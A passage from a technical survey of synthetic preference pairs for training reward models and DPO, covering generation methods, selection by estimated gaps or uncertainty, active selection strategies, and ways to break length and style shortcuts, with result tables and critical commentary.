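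| Two ordinary responses | 70.2% | 76.6% | 85.0% |
| Best with a random response | 69.5% | 76.1% | 87.0% |
| Best with worst | 72.5% | 79.7% | 90.4% |

Adding pairs of ordinary responses labelled by the base model slightly hurt results, as their frequent labelling errors would suggest. Pairing the best response with a random one, much as UltraFeedback does, lowered accuracy but raised the win rate. Only pairing the best response with the worst improved every measure.

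Pace and colleagues report accuracy gains of up to about 2.3%, compared with a gain of about 1% from doubling the amount of human data, which they cite from the early summarisation work. The 2.3% is a relative increase, from 70.9% to 72.5%, or 1.6 percentage points, so the advantage over human data may be smaller than it looks. They suggest the method did well partly because many of the human comparisons were off-policy. The sampled responses were orders of magnitude more probable under the policy than the responses in the human dataset.

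Two optional filters improved the results further. One keeps only pairs for which the base model is especially confident of the label, and it raised both accuracy and the quality of best-of-N choices. The other discards pairs whose responses are improbable under the policy. It improved accuracy less but gave better best-of-N choices. With human labels, discarding the low-confidence ones had usually hurt. The team's explanation is that developers can replace discarded synthetic pairs cheaply, and that a human label on a close pair is more trustworthy than a model's.

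They also repeated the whole process, using each new reward model as the next base model. Accuracy gains on the human test pairs shrank, but best-of-N choices improved significantly, so a developer who looked only at that accuracy would have stopped too early.

### Fixing the label before writing the response

In *RMBoost*, Shen, Xu and colleagues (2024) choose the preference label before generating the second response. A language model writes a first response, and the developer decides whether the second should be better or worse. The model then writes the second response based on the first, the chosen label and a list of quality aspects such as relevance and completeness. In one example, it makes a summary worse in coverage and accuracy. An AI judge can check the finished pairs and remove failures. The size of the quality gap between the two responses depends on how thoroughly the model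 edits the first.

The team generated pairs with Google's PaLM 2-L and tested reward models on question answering, UltraFeedback and Reddit summaries. The table gives accuracy in per cent for the smallest Gemini model, trained on synthetic pairs either alone or mixed with the original dataset. Training on the original data alone gave 63.67, 79.69 and 74.61.

| Test and training data | AI judge | West-of-N | RLCD | RMBoost |
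|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, synthetic | 56.25 | 59.38 | 60.16 | 61.33 |
| Questions, mixed | 61.33 | 60.94 | 64.06 | 67.97 |
| UltraFeedback, synthetic | 62.89 | 73.05 | 73.44 | 74.61 |
| UltraFeedback, mixed | 76.17 | 88.28 | 88.67 | 90.23 |
| Summaries, synthetic | 68.75 | 70.31 | 70.70 | 71.48 |
| Summaries, mixed | 73.83 | 75.00 | 76.56 | 77.34 |

No synthetic dataset matched the original data on its own, but the comparison favours the original data because the test pairs come from the same source. In the mixtures, pairs labelled by the AI judge lowered accuracy on all three tasks, while RMBoost pairs raised it by 4.3, 10.5 and 2.7 points. The UltraFeedback result doesn't involve human labels, since GPT-4 rated the original responses. The team also kept only UltraFeedback pairs whose ratings differed by at least 1.5, so the test pairs for that task have fairly obvious winners.

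The ranking of the synthetic methods is less certain than it looks in the table. Every accuracy there is a whole multiple of 1/256, so each was probably measured on 256 test pairs. If so, RMBoost's lead over RLCD is two to ten pairs per row, which could be due to chance. Across the two Gemini models and a small PaLM model, RMBoost beat RLCD in 12 of 18 comparisons, tied in two and lost in four. All four losses occurred when training used only synthetic pairs.

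RLCD beat West-of-N in all 18 comparisons, whereas Pace and colleagues had found the opposite. The generator was stronger than theirs, which helps RLCD because it relies on the generator following instructions. Accuracy on existing pairs also leaves out much of West-of-N's benefit, which appeared mainly in best-of-N sampling.

Shen, Xu and colleagues tested which parts of their method matter. Replacing the named aspects with a plain request for a good or bad response reduced accuracy on questions from 67.97% to 63.67%, the same as with the original data alone. Skipping the judge's check lowered results by at most 1.2 points. Using an existing high-quality response as the winner, and generating only a worse one, improved results on questions and summaries but not on UltraFeedback. The standard method uses about 30% more tokens than RLCD, and this variant would reduce that overhead.

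The team also argues mathematically that editing one response distorts training less than prompting for both. They divide the probability of each synthetic pair by its probability in real data, so a ratio near 1 means little distortion. RLCD changes the distribution of both responses, while RMBoost changes only that of the second. But their derivation cancels the probability that the label is correct. If an edit fails and the "worse" response is better, that probability is near zero and the ratio becomes very large. The argument therefore compares the two methods fairly only if both produce correct labels equally often.

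### Pairs that exist only as embeddings

Tao, Du and Li (2025), in *Limited Preference Data?*, generate synthetic comparisons as embeddings instead of text. They start with 1,000 human comparisons and use a language model to convert each response into an embedding. They then train a variational autoencoder, a small network that compresses each embedding into 16 numbers and reconstructs it. Adding a little random noise to the 16 numbers before reconstruction gives a new embedding near the original. Each synthetic comparison pairs a new version of the winner with a new version of the loser and keeps the original label.

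Their first theorem shows that the quality gap in the new pair is at least the original gap minus two errors, one proportional to σ√d and the other to the reconstruction error. Here σ is the size of the noise and d is the number of compressed dimensions (16 in this case). The label is therefore guaranteed to stay correct when the original gap exceeds the sum of the two errors, and near-ties are the pairs most likely to end up with the wrong winner. A term in the autoencoder's training loss pushes winners and losers apart, but the method doesn't deliberately widen gaps during sampling.

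The team trained small reward models on the embeddings and used them to pick the best of 16 responses. A larger reward model scored the choices in place of human judges. On the Anthropic dialogue data, the average score rose from 1.43 with the original comparisons to about 2.2 with eight times as many. Generating extra responses as text and labelling them with an existing reward model raised the score to 1.73 for the same small reward model and 1.93 for a fully trained language model. Creating the embeddings took 0.2 hours, compared with 3.6 hours for the text method.

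Adding noise directly to the original embeddings hardly helped, so the improvement depends on the compressed representation. The amount of noise also mattered. With four times the original data, the score was 1.96 at a noise variance of 0.01, but 1.63 at 0.001 and 1.51 at 1. Pushing winners and losers too far apart made the results worse, which Tao and colleagues attribute to the pairs becoming too easy.

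This method takes few resources and gets more out of a small dataset, but nobody can read the new pairs to check them. The pairs also stay close to the original responses, so the reward model is unlikely to learn from them about kinds of text or error that the original dataset lacks.

### Weak responses with a reliable difference

The winner in a pair doesn't have to be a good response. ALMoST, an early method that Shen, Xu and colleagues describe, pairs responses from a stronger and a weaker model and assumes that the stronger model's is better. *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2025) tests how weak the winner can be. The researchers used DPO to train an 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3 model on pairs whose winners came from Qwen-2.5-3B-Instruct, a much smaller model. The trained model scored 0.4 points higher on average than the official Tülu 3 model, which was trained on winners that relied on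 supervision from strong models.

In another test, using a small Llama model's responses as the winners raised the Tülu model's score on grade-school mathematics problems by 5.5 points, even though the Llama model was worse at these problems. A model can evidently learn a skill from the difference between two responses even when neither demonstrates it well.

These results are for DPO, but a reward model might learn from weak pairs in the same way, because the Bradley–Terry loss also depends only on the difference between the two responses' scores. However, a reward model has to score responses from an improving policy, and pairs of weak responses may contain none of the subtle errors that stronger models make.

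### Winners from a ranking of errors

*Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention* (Franzone, Noël and colleagues, 2026) takes ordinary model responses and uses a fixed rule to determine the winner. The experiment started with 100 expert-written questions on criminal law in the Australian state of Victoria. Each question came with six sets of retrieved passages, three that contained the answer and three that didn't. Four models answered each question once with each set, which gave 2,400 responses.

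An AI judge labelled each response separately, recording whether it attempted an answer and, if so, whether it was faithful to the passages, correct and complete. When the passages contain the answer, the rule compares two responses on these points in that order, and the first difference decides the winner. For example, an incomplete answer that the passages fully support beats a complete one they only partly support. When the passages don't contain the answer, a response that declines to answer beats one that attempts it. Dropping ties left 1,220 of the 3,600 possible pairs.

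The judge never compares two responses directly, so the choice of judge matters only if different labels change the outcome of the rule. The team repeated the labelling with three other judges. Of the 1,220 pair directions, 91.7% stayed the same, 1.2% reversed, and the remaining 7% presumably became ties.

This stability comes mostly from the easiest decisions. In 957 of the pairs, one response attempted an answer and the other didn't, and the direction stayed the same in 99.8% of them. The judges preserved the direction in only about 164 of the other 263 pairs, or 62%. Reversals were uncommon even among these, but the judges often disagreed about whether the responses differed, particularly in faithfulness. All the judges were language models, and Franzone and colleagues note that agreement among them doesn't replace checks by lawyers.

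The 957 pairs also had a strong length pattern. When an attempted answer beat a refusal, the winner averaged 94 tokens and the loser 11. When a refusal beat an attempted answer, the averages were 12 and 104. In the other 263 pairs, winners and losers were about equally long. The team trained Ministral-8B on the pairs with DPO and counted a test pair as correct if the model gave the winner a higher average log-probability per token. Training on the original pairs raised accuracy only from 59.3% to 61.9%. After the team rewrote refusals and losing responses to balance the lengths, accuracy reached 81.8%, and adding general-purpose pairs raised it to 84.9%. The test set apparently included rewritten refusals, so the model may have gained partly by recognising their wording. Since the test compared log-probabilities, a reward model with a separate scoring layer might respond to length differently.

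### Wide gaps and the generator's idea of quality

Most of these methods make labels reliable by favouring pairs with a large quality gap, but a label carries little information when the winner is very obvious. Yang and colleagues suggest that a developer with a strong enough judge could instead generate responses that are closer in quality.

A developer who uses built-in winners also adopts the generating or scoring model's standard of quality. If a model associates helpfulness with long answers, instructing it to be helpful will consistently produce longer winners. Shen, Xu and colleagues found that winners were usually longer than losers in both RLCD and RMBoost pairs, although RMBoost's length ratios were closer to those in the original data. Checking the pairs with the same model is unlikely to reveal such a preference.

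Wide gaps can make the problem worse even when the labels are correct. Suppose a base model scores a response as its true quality plus half its length, where quality and length are independent and measured in standard deviations. If the model labels two random responses, the better one wins in 85% of pairs and the longer one in 65%. If it pairs the highest- and lowest-scoring of 64 responses, the better one wins almost every time, but the longer one also wins in 95% of pairs. A reward model could predict nearly all of these labels from length alone, and an audit of the labels would find almost no errors. Pairs that differ in only one controlled feature, such as correctness at a fixed length, remove this shortcut.

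## Experiments that select pairs by estimated gap or uncertainty

Synthetic comparisons rarely come with human votes, so a developer who wants to select them by how clear or contested they are needs a substitute for annotator agreement, usually a score that a model calculates. Some teams that have selected training pairs this way report that the closest pairs train the best models, while others report that those pairs harm training the most.

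### Substitutes for annotator agreement

The simplest substitute is a reward model's estimated gap, which the Bradley–Terry model converts into a predicted vote share. This prediction depends on the reward model's accuracy, and the two large public reward models that Zhang and colleagues tested did no better than chance at distinguishing pairs that annotators disagreed on from pairs they agreed on.

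A developer can also train several reward models and measure how much their gaps vary. Suppose three reward models give one pair gaps of 0.1, 0 and −0.1, and a second pair gaps of 3, 0 and −3. Both pairs have an average gap of zero, but only the first looks like a tie. A human label would be more useful on the second pair, because the models have learned different things about it from their data. A small spread is weak evidence that the models are right, because models with the same starting point and training data can share an error.

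A developer can ask an AI judge the same question many times and count the votes, read the probability the judge assigns to each answer, or have the judge rate the two responses separately and subtract one score from the other. Repeated votes measure how consistent the judge is, which may differ from how divided people would be.

The last substitute, the implied gap, comes from a model trained with DPO. It is the model's implicit reward for the labelled winner minus its implicit reward for the loser. If training doubled the winner's probability and halved the loser's, the gap is β(log 2 − log 0.5) ≈ 1.39β, where β is DPO's constant. A negative gap means that training raised the loser's probability relative to the winner's, contrary to the label.

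These measures can conflict on a single pair. *Larger or Smaller Reward Margins to Select Preferences for Alignment?* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from a dataset labelled by a reward model. The reward model scored an incorrect answer 6.2 points above the correct one, so the dataset records the incorrect answer as the winner. The language model to be trained had an implied gap of −5.5, which favours the correct answer. (The team calculated this gap from the average log-probability per token, because the DPO version is zero before training starts.) The table applies five possible selection rules to this pair.

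| Selection rule | Value for this pair | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the largest reward-model gaps | 6.2 | Keep |
| Keep the lowest implied gaps, counting negative ones as lowest | −5.5 | Keep |
| Keep the implied gaps closest to zero | 5.5 away from zero | Drop |
| Keep pairs on which the two gaps agree | 11.7 apart | Drop |
| Send pairs on which the two gaps disagree to an annotator | 11.7 apart | Relabel |

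Two of the rules keep a mislabelled pair, one because it looks easy and the other because it looks hard.

Such conflicts seem to be common. In *Less is More*, Deng, Zhong and colleagues (2025) plotted reward-model gaps against implied gaps for the UltraFeedback dataset and found only a weak correlation. Pairs with large positive implied gaps had reward-model gaps that ranged from strongly positive to strongly negative. Implied gaps from two sizes of the same Llama model (1 billion and 3 billion parameters) correlated strongly. A developer who checks an implied gap against another size of the same model will therefore usually find agreement, whether or not the label is right.

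Different external judgments agree better with each other. *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* (Pang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports a clear positive correlation on UltraFeedback between the difference in a language model's ratings of two responses and the gap in a strong reward model's scores. The distance between the responses' embeddings correlated negatively with the rating difference, so two responses can have very different embeddings and may still be close in quality.

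### Reward models trained on small implied gaps

Qi, Xu and Jin (2025), in *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap*, tested whether a reward model learns more from hard pairs. They used four datasets: SHP, which contains human preferences, and three synthetic ones. They calculated implied gaps with an existing DPO-trained Llama 3 model and kept the 10% of pairs with the lowest gaps in each dataset. They then trained a separate reward model, based on the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2, and tested it on RewardBench. The table gives overall accuracy in per cent.

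| Dataset | Pairs in full dataset | Lowest-gap 10% | Random 10% | All pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHP | 385,000 | 70.6 | 68.8 | 70.1 |
| Skywork | 77,000 | 75.9 | 71.9 | 78.1 |
| UltraFeedback | 61,000 | 73.3 | 70.2 | 73.9 |
| RLHFlow | 100,000 | 75.2 | 73.9 | 75.6 |

The lowest-gap pairs beat a random sample of the same size on all four datasets, by 1.3 to 4.0 points. They beat the full dataset only on SHP. The paper reports that the selected pairs did better than the full dataset in over 67.5% of cases, but in its table of reward-model results they did better on 11 of 20 scores, or 55%.

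The overall scores combine gains on some subjects with losses on others. On Skywork, the lowest-gap pairs raised accuracy on difficult chat questions to 77.9%, compared with 64.3% for random pairs and 68.9% for the full dataset. On reasoning questions they reached only 61.4%, compared with 63.4% for random pairs and 83.5% for the full dataset. The lowest-gap pairs from SHP and RLHFlow also did worse than random pairs on reasoning. This may be because the Llama model used for selection already handled many of the reasoning pairs well, so the rule discarded them as easy even though the smaller reward model still needed them.

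The choice of how many pairs to keep matters even more. On SHP, Qi and colleagues varied the share:

| Share of SHP kept, lowest gaps first | RewardBench accuracy |
|---|---|
| 5% | 62.8% |
| 10% | 70.6% |
| 15% | 71.1% |
| 20% | 70.8% |
| 30% | 69.8% |
| 50% | 69.9% |
| 100% | 70.1% |

Many labels in the 5% subset of SHP may be wrong, which would explain the drop better than a shortage of data alone. The lowest gaps are strongly negative, so this subset contains the pairs whose labels disagree most with the selecting model's scores. It still has about 19,000 pairs, whereas the 10% subset of UltraFeedback gave 73.3% with only about 6,100.

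The justification for the method does not address this problem. During DPO training, each pair's gradient has a weight of σ(−gap), ignoring constants. The weight is 0.05 for a gap of 3 and 0.5 for a gap of zero. Qi and colleagues conclude that pairs near zero give the strongest learning signal, because they assume that gaps in well-labelled data are never negative. But at a gap of −3 the weight is 0.95, and their ranking puts such pairs first. A mislabelled pair can therefore produce a very large gradient in the wrong direction. In addition, the argument applies to gaps calculated with the model being trained, but the team used a different model.

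Response length alone did not explain the result. The selected pairs had longer responses than average, but choosing the longest 10% of Skywork pairs gave an accuracy of 73.0%, compared with 75.9% for the lowest gaps. Dividing each implicit reward by the response's length lowered accuracy to 74.2%. Calculating the gaps with Gemma 2 models gave 74.9%, and with Tülu 3 models 75.0%, so the choice of selecting model made little difference on that dataset.

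### DPO results for small and large gaps

Qi and colleagues also used their 10% subsets to train an 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3 model with DPO. They tested it on AlpacaEval 2, where an AI judge compares the trained model's answers to 805 prompts with those of a reference model. The length-controlled win rate, which corrects for the judge's tendency to favour long answers, was 0.9 to 1.3 points higher for the lowest-gap pairs than for random pairs across the four datasets. With win rates around 18%, sampling error alone gives a 95% interval of about ±2.7 points, so none of these gains is convincing on its own. The raw win rates were also higher on every dataset, which makes a small real benefit more likely.

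Deng and colleagues found nearly the opposite. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model with DPO on 2,000 pairs at a time, choosing those whose gaps were the most positive, closest to zero or most negative. They took the reward-model gaps from a strong public reward model and the implied gaps from a small model they had trained on 2,000 random pairs from the same dataset. The table gives win rates in per cent, as judged by GPT-4.

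| Training pairs | Reddit summaries | Anthropic dialogue | UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 46.50 | 84.25 | 82.86 |
| Reward-model gap, most positive | 66.25 | 82.25 | 91.18 |
| Reward-model gap, near zero | 42.00 | 76.50 | 73.29 |
| Reward-model gap, most negative | 22.00 | 69.75 | 25.84 |
| Implied gap, most positive | 30.75 | 92.25 | 89.81 |
| Implied gap, near zero | 43.00 | 81.25 | 77.14 |
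| Implied gap, most negative | 19.75 | 32.00 | 37.02 |
| Both gaps combined | 83.25 | 90.25 | 91.68 |
| Full dataset | 36.75 | 92.00 | 80.99 |

Pairs with near-zero gaps did worse than random pairs in all six comparisons, and pairs with the most negative gaps did far worse still. Large positive gaps usually helped, but neither measure of the gap is reliable alone. The implied gap failed on the summaries, and the reward-model gap did slightly worse than random on the dialogues.

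The combined method turns each gap into a rough probability that the label is correct. It sets gaps below a chosen lower limit to 0 and gaps above an upper limit to 1, with a straight line between. It then combines two such probabilities, p₁ and p₂, as

p = p₁p₂ / [p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)].

If both sources give 0.9, the result is 0.99. If one gives 0.9 and the other 0.2, the result is 0.69, so a pair needs high values from both to rank near the top. The formula assumes that the two sources' errors are independent given the true preference, which is more plausible for a reward model and an implied gap than for two models of the same family.

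In a larger test, Deng and colleagues selected 6,000 pairs this way from each of two versions of UltraFeedback, a tenth of each dataset, and used them to train two Llama 3 8B models. Length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2 were 1.4 to 4.1 points higher than with training on the full dataset. Part of the benefit may come from the strong public reward model, since selecting pairs by its scores adds information from that model to the training data.

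Pang and colleagues used another gap, the difference between the ratings a language model gave the two responses. They divided UltraFeedback into three levels of difficulty, sampled 5,000 pairs from each, and trained Llama 3 8B on each sample with DPO. Win rates on AlpacaEval 2 fell steadily as the gap narrowed.

When two responses are very similar, DPO can lower the probability of both, since its loss depends only on the difference between them. Pang and colleagues therefore apply DPO to the pairs with wider gaps, starting with the easiest, and use supervised training on the 7,387 pairs with a rating gap below 0.5. The supervised training teaches the model to reproduce the winning response without using the losing one, so it can't lower the winner's probability in the way DPO can.

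The repair raised Llama's length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 9.4% to 14.4%, and its raw win rate from 16.8% to 36.7%. But on Arena-Hard, a similar benchmark with harder questions, the win rate fell from 20.4% to 16.6%. On Mistral 7B, the method raised the length-controlled win rate from 5.1% to 7.7% and left the Arena-Hard win rate almost unchanged.

The gains were also sensitive to which pairs received the supervised training. Raising the threshold from 0.5 to 1 cut Llama's length-controlled win rate to 6.5%, below that of plain DPO, and raising it to 1.5 cut the win rate to 3.8%. Swapping the closest tenth of the dataset with the next closest tenth, to imitate rating errors, lowered the win rate to 8.7%. This removed the whole length-controlled gain over plain DPO, although the paper presents the result as evidence of robustness.

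### Possible reasons for the conflict

The experiments disagree partly because they measure different gaps. A large reward-model gap suggests that the responses differ in quality, while a small implied gap suggests that the model hasn't yet learned the difference. A pair can have both properties. Huang and colleagues score pairs by

|reward-model gap| − |implied gap|,

and keep those with the highest values. The absolute values protect against contradictory labels. Without them, the mislabelled pair with gaps of 6.2 and −5.5 would score 11.7, almost seven times the dataset's average. With them, it scores 0.7, below the average of about 1.3. GPT-4 agreed with the reward model's labels more often on pairs chosen with the absolute values than on pairs chosen without them.

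Huang and colleagues used this score to select 40% of the pairs, about 24,000, for training with SimPO, a variant of DPO that uses average log-probabilities. Compared with training on a random 40%, this raised scores on AlpacaEval 2 by 2.5 points for a Llama model and 6.2 for a Gemma model, and on Arena-Hard by 4.7 and 7.1. Selecting only for large reward-model gaps, or only for small implied gaps, also beat random selection, though by less. Selecting large gaps and selecting small gaps can therefore both help when the gaps are measured differently.

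This can't be the whole explanation, because Deng and colleagues and Qi and colleagues both used implied gaps to select UltraFeedback pairs for DPO, but got different results for low gaps. Label noise may account for much of the remaining difference. When a selecting model contradicts a label, either the model or the label is wrong. Suppose 5% of labels are wrong, the model ranks the worse response higher in 30% of pairs, and these errors are independent. The model then contradicts 32% of labels, and only 11% of those are wrong. If 20% of labels are wrong and the model errs on 10% of pairs, it contradicts 26% of labels, and 69% of those are wrong.

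Pairs whose labels the selecting model contradicts are therefore useful hard examples when the labels are good, but mostly errors when the model is more accurate than the labels. As the selecting model improves, the pairs it contradicts become worse training data but better candidates for relabelling. The results for SHP fit this account, since accuracy collapsed when Qi and colleagues kept only the pairs with the lowest 5% of gaps and recovered when they added the next 5%. Deng and colleagues chose 2,000 pairs from each dataset, about 3% of UltraFeedback, so their most negative subsets came from the extreme end of the ranking, where labelling errors are likely to be most common.

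Noise explains the harm from near-zero gaps less well, since such pairs may be uninformative near-ties. Pang and colleagues trained Llama on 2,000 pairs whose responses had identical ratings, and its length-controlled win rate fell from 3.7% to between 2.7% and 2.9%. But Mistral improved slightly in the same experiment, and the win rates are too low to support much of a conclusion.

The benefit of selecting pairs also depends on the training objective. Huang and colleagues further tested their score on self-generated data. Adding 10,000 pairs selected by the score gave the Llama model a length-controlled win rate of 43.8% under SimPO, compared with 35.8% for 10,000 additional UltraFeedback pairs. Under DPO, the win rates were 42.8% and 42.7%. The score's implied gap uses SimPO's definition of reward, which may be why it worked better with SimPO.

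The evidence against close pairs is weaker for reward models. A reward model doesn't generate text, so it doesn't matter if the probability of both responses falls. Bradley–Terry training also has no direct counterpart to training only on the winner, which helped with DPO. Of the four teams, only Qi and colleagues trained reward models, and their low-gap pairs beat random ones. But a low implied gap isn't the same as a small quality gap. Gooding and Mansoor used human votes to identify contested pairs, and those pairs produced the worst reward model in their experiment.

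### Choosing which responses to label

These experiments selected from pairs that already had labels, whereas in active selection a developer starts with unlabelled responses and uses a model to decide which two to compare. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) compared several strategies on the same prompts. For each prompt, 30 open-weight language models wrote a response. Small networks, which all took the same fixed embeddings as input, then estimated each response's score. The team used the average of these estimates as the score and their standard deviation as the uncertainty. After each batch of prompts, the team labelled the selected pairs with an AI judge and retrained the networks.

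An example shows how the strategies differ. Suppose that the networks give four responses to one prompt the following estimates.

| Response | Estimated score | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| A | 2.0 | 0.2 |
| B | 1.8 | 0.2 |
| C | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| D | −0.5 | 0.2 |

InfoMax chooses the pair whose outcome is least certain. If each score could be higher or lower by its uncertainty, the chance that C beats D ranges from σ(−0.2) = 45% to σ(2.2) = 90%. This is the widest range of any pair, so InfoMax picks C and D.

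DeltaUCB chooses the pair with the largest plausible gap. Here it picks A and D, because A's highest plausible score is 2.2 and D's lowest is −0.7, and the difference of 2.9 is the largest for any pair. Double Reverse Thompson Sampling (DRTS) also favours large gaps but adds randomness. It draws a plausible score for every response, does this a second time, and pairs the highest-scoring response from one draw with the lowest-scoring response from the other. It would usually pick A and D, but sometimes C in place of either.

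Double Thompson Sampling (DTS) draws scores at random too, but takes the highest-scoring response from each of two draws, so it would most often pick A and B. MaxMinLCB also picks A and B here. It selects the response with the best worst-case result against any rival, then pairs it with the rival that produces that worst case. Both methods come from research on finding the best option quickly, which is why they compare two good responses.

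The remaining strategies don't use the networks. MaxMin has the judge rate all 30 responses and pairs the best with the worst. The UltraFeedback method pairs the best of four responses with a random one of the other three. DeltaQwen always pairs a response from the 32-billion-parameter Qwen 3 model with one from the 0.6-billion-parameter model, and labels the larger model's response as the winner.

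Melikidze and colleagues used each dataset to train a new reward model and, separately, a language model with DPO. Both started from the same 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3 model. The table gives improvements over that model in percentage points. The DPO figure is an average over tests of mathematics, instruction-following, truthfulness and AlpacaEval 2. The team treats differences below 2 points for reward models and 0.8 points for DPO as noise.

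| Strategy | Responses judged per prompt | Reward model, RewardBench 2 | DPO, average of four tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random pair | 2 | 27.8 | 4.6 |
| UltraFeedback method | 4 | 28.7 | 3.6 |
| MaxMin | 30 | 31.8 | 11.1 |
| DeltaQwen | 0 | 10.0 | 13.7 |
| InfoMax | 2 | 29.7 | 1.6 |
| DTS | 2 | 22.4 | 2.3 |
| MaxMinLCB | 2 | 23.0 | 1.6 |
| DRTS | 2 | 31.2 | 12.7 |
| DeltaUCB | 2 | 33.9 | 12.0 |

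For reward models, DeltaUCB performed best, beating random pairs by 6.1 points. Choosing the most uncertain pairs gained only 1.9 points over random, just within the noise. DTS and MaxMinLCB did clearly worse than random, and Melikidze and colleagues found that both methods had often paired two strong answers. In simulations by Sun and colleagues, pairing two middle-ranked responses failed for much the same reason.

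MaxMin used no estimate of uncertainty, yet it scored only 2.1 points below DeltaUCB and slightly above DRTS. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from a wide gap between the paired responses. The networks mainly reduced the number of responses that had to be judged to find such pairs, from 30 per prompt to two.

DeltaQwen gave the best DPO results, although its pairs trained by far the worst reward model. Much of its lead came from AlpacaEval 2. On the other three tests, DRTS gained an average of 8.3 points and DeltaQwen 7.7, a difference within the noise. DeltaQwen also did much worse with the DPO variants SimPO and IPO.

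Melikidze and colleagues attribute DeltaQwen's poor reward model to a lack of variety. Since the larger Qwen model's response is always preferred, a reward model can predict the labels by recognising that model's style, without learning what makes an answer better. Recognising the style helps little on RewardBench 2, where the responses come from other sources. In DPO, however, imitating the style can improve the answers, at least according to an AI judge.

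The amount of data also affected DPO and reward modelling differently. With DRTS or DeltaUCB, 5,000 to 10,000 pairs were enough for the DPO model to beat one trained on 60,000 random pairs. Reward models improved more slowly and needed about 40,000 selected pairs to match those trained on the original UltraFeedback dataset. When the team repeated the experiment with prompts from the Skywork dataset, which its developers had curated for reward modelling, the original Skywork pairs produced a better reward model than any of the selected sets.

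Active selection saves labels but not computation, because all 30 models still have to answer every prompt. This suits a developer who pays experts for each label. If an AI judge labels the pairs, generating the responses may cost more than judging them, and a simpler method with fewer candidates could be better.

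## Experiments that vary one feature of a response

In the ActiveUltraFeedback experiments, a reward model trained on pairs of responses from a large and a small Qwen model performed poorly, probably because it could predict the labels from the larger model's style alone. Reward models can also rely on length in this way.

Suppose a dataset has 1,000 pairs, each with a correct and an incorrect answer. The correct answer is always labelled as preferred, and it is also the longer one in 800 pairs. A reward model that only measures length predicts 80% of the labels. Now suppose the model also has a signal that identifies the correct answer 75% of the time, independently of length. Bradley–Terry training gives an answer a reward advantage of log(0.8/0.2) = 1.39 for being longer and log(0.75/0.25) = 1.10 for appearing correct, so the model prefers the longer answer whenever the two signals conflict.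 On new pairs where length is unrelated to correctness, it is right half the time, while a reward model that ignored length would be right 75% of the time.

The problem is that correctness and length vary together across the dataset, even though no single pair is faulty. Neither annotator agreement nor the quality gap reveals this, because annotators could be unanimous on all 1,000 pairs and the correct answer could be far better in each. Selecting pairs with wide estimated gaps can strengthen the link between correctness and length.

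The developer could add 600 pairs in which the correct answer is shorter. Length then no longer predicts which answer is preferred, so the reward model has to rely on correctness. Its accuracy falls from 80% to 75% on pairs like the original ones but rises substantially on other pairs. A small loss of accuracy on ordinary test pairs can therefore be a sign that the model has stopped using a shortcut.

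Real datasets have imbalances of this kind. Liu, Xiong and colleagues (2024) found in *RRM* that the longer response won in about 60% of pairs in a mixture of eight public datasets. Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) examined 2,500 pairs from the Skywork dataset in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* and found that when only one response used a list format, it won 65.5% of the time. The effect on policies can be large. According to a summary in *Brevity is the Soul of Inference Efficiency* (2026), Singhal and colleagues found that a reward based only on length reproduced most of the improvement that chat models gained from reinforcement learning.

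A reward model may give longer responses higher scores even if its training labels are not skewed towards length. *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (2025) reports a correlation of 0.53 between length and score for a Bradley–Terry model trained on Skywork data, even though the team saw no explicit preference for length in that data.

### Pairs that separate quality from style

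In the linear model, a pair's label gives information only about the features that differ between its two responses. The table shows four kinds of pair, with each difference calculated as the first response minus the second.

| Pair | Correctness | Length | Label | Effect on the reward model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | +1 | +1 | First wins | Raises the weights on correctness and length together |
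| Causal | +1 | 0 | First wins | Raises the weight on correctness |
| Neutral | 0 | +1 | Tie | Moves the weight on length towards zero |
| Conflicting | +1 | −1 | First wins | Raises the weight on correctness and lowers the weight on length |

A tie is a soft label of 50%, so its loss is lowest, at 0.69, when the two scores are equal, and rises to 1.13 when they differ by 2. The loss on conflicting pairs with hard labels instead keeps falling as the weight on length becomes more negative, so too many of these pairs can train a reward model to penalise length.

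### Responses borrowed from other prompts

Liu and colleagues make such pairs without editing any text. For each prompt, they add both responses from two other randomly chosen pairs, which gives six responses and 15 possible pairs. One is the original pair. In eight, only one response was written for the prompt, and they label it the winner even if it lost its original comparison. In the remaining six, neither response was written for the prompt, and they label the pair a tie.

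A long response that won its original comparison now also appears as the rejected, off-topic response in another, so length predicts the label poorly. By contrast, each response kept its own prompt in the cross-prompt comparisons that Sun and colleagues simulated.

Most of the new pairs are too easy to be useful. The team therefore scored a random half of them with an ordinary reward model and kept those where the predicted probability was at least 0.2 away from the label. A tie is labelled 0.5, so the team kept a tie only if the prediction was at most 0.3 or at least 0.7, meaning the ordinary model scored one irrelevant response clearly higher than the other. About a third of the scored pairs were kept, and the dataset grew from 700,000 pairs to 2.4 million.

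The table gives RewardBench accuracy in per cent for a 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model that takes both responses as input.

| Training data | Chat | Difficult chat | Safety | Reasoning | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original pairs | 97.77 | 51.54 | 78.54 | 94.58 | 80.61 |
| With borrowed responses | 96.51 | 65.57 | 83.90 | 90.62 | 84.15 |

The 14-point gain on difficult chat questions came with a 4-point loss on reasoning. Liu and colleagues suggest that style matters less in mathematics and code. In best-of-64 sampling, the new reward model raised the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 40.5% to 62.8%, while the average chosen response shrank from 2,992 characters to 1,770.

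The new reward model also trained on more than three times as many pairs, so these comparisons don't isolate the effect of the borrowed responses. In a more direct test, the team planted a shortcut in the training data by adding "Sure, here is the response:" to a tenth of the winning responses. They then added the phrase to some of the candidates in best-of-N sampling, and the model trained with borrowed responses chose those candidates less often than the ordinary model did.

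Without the ties, the length-controlled win rate of a policy trained with DPO on the reward model's labels fell only slightly, from 52.5% to 51.7%.

### Rewriting one quality at a time

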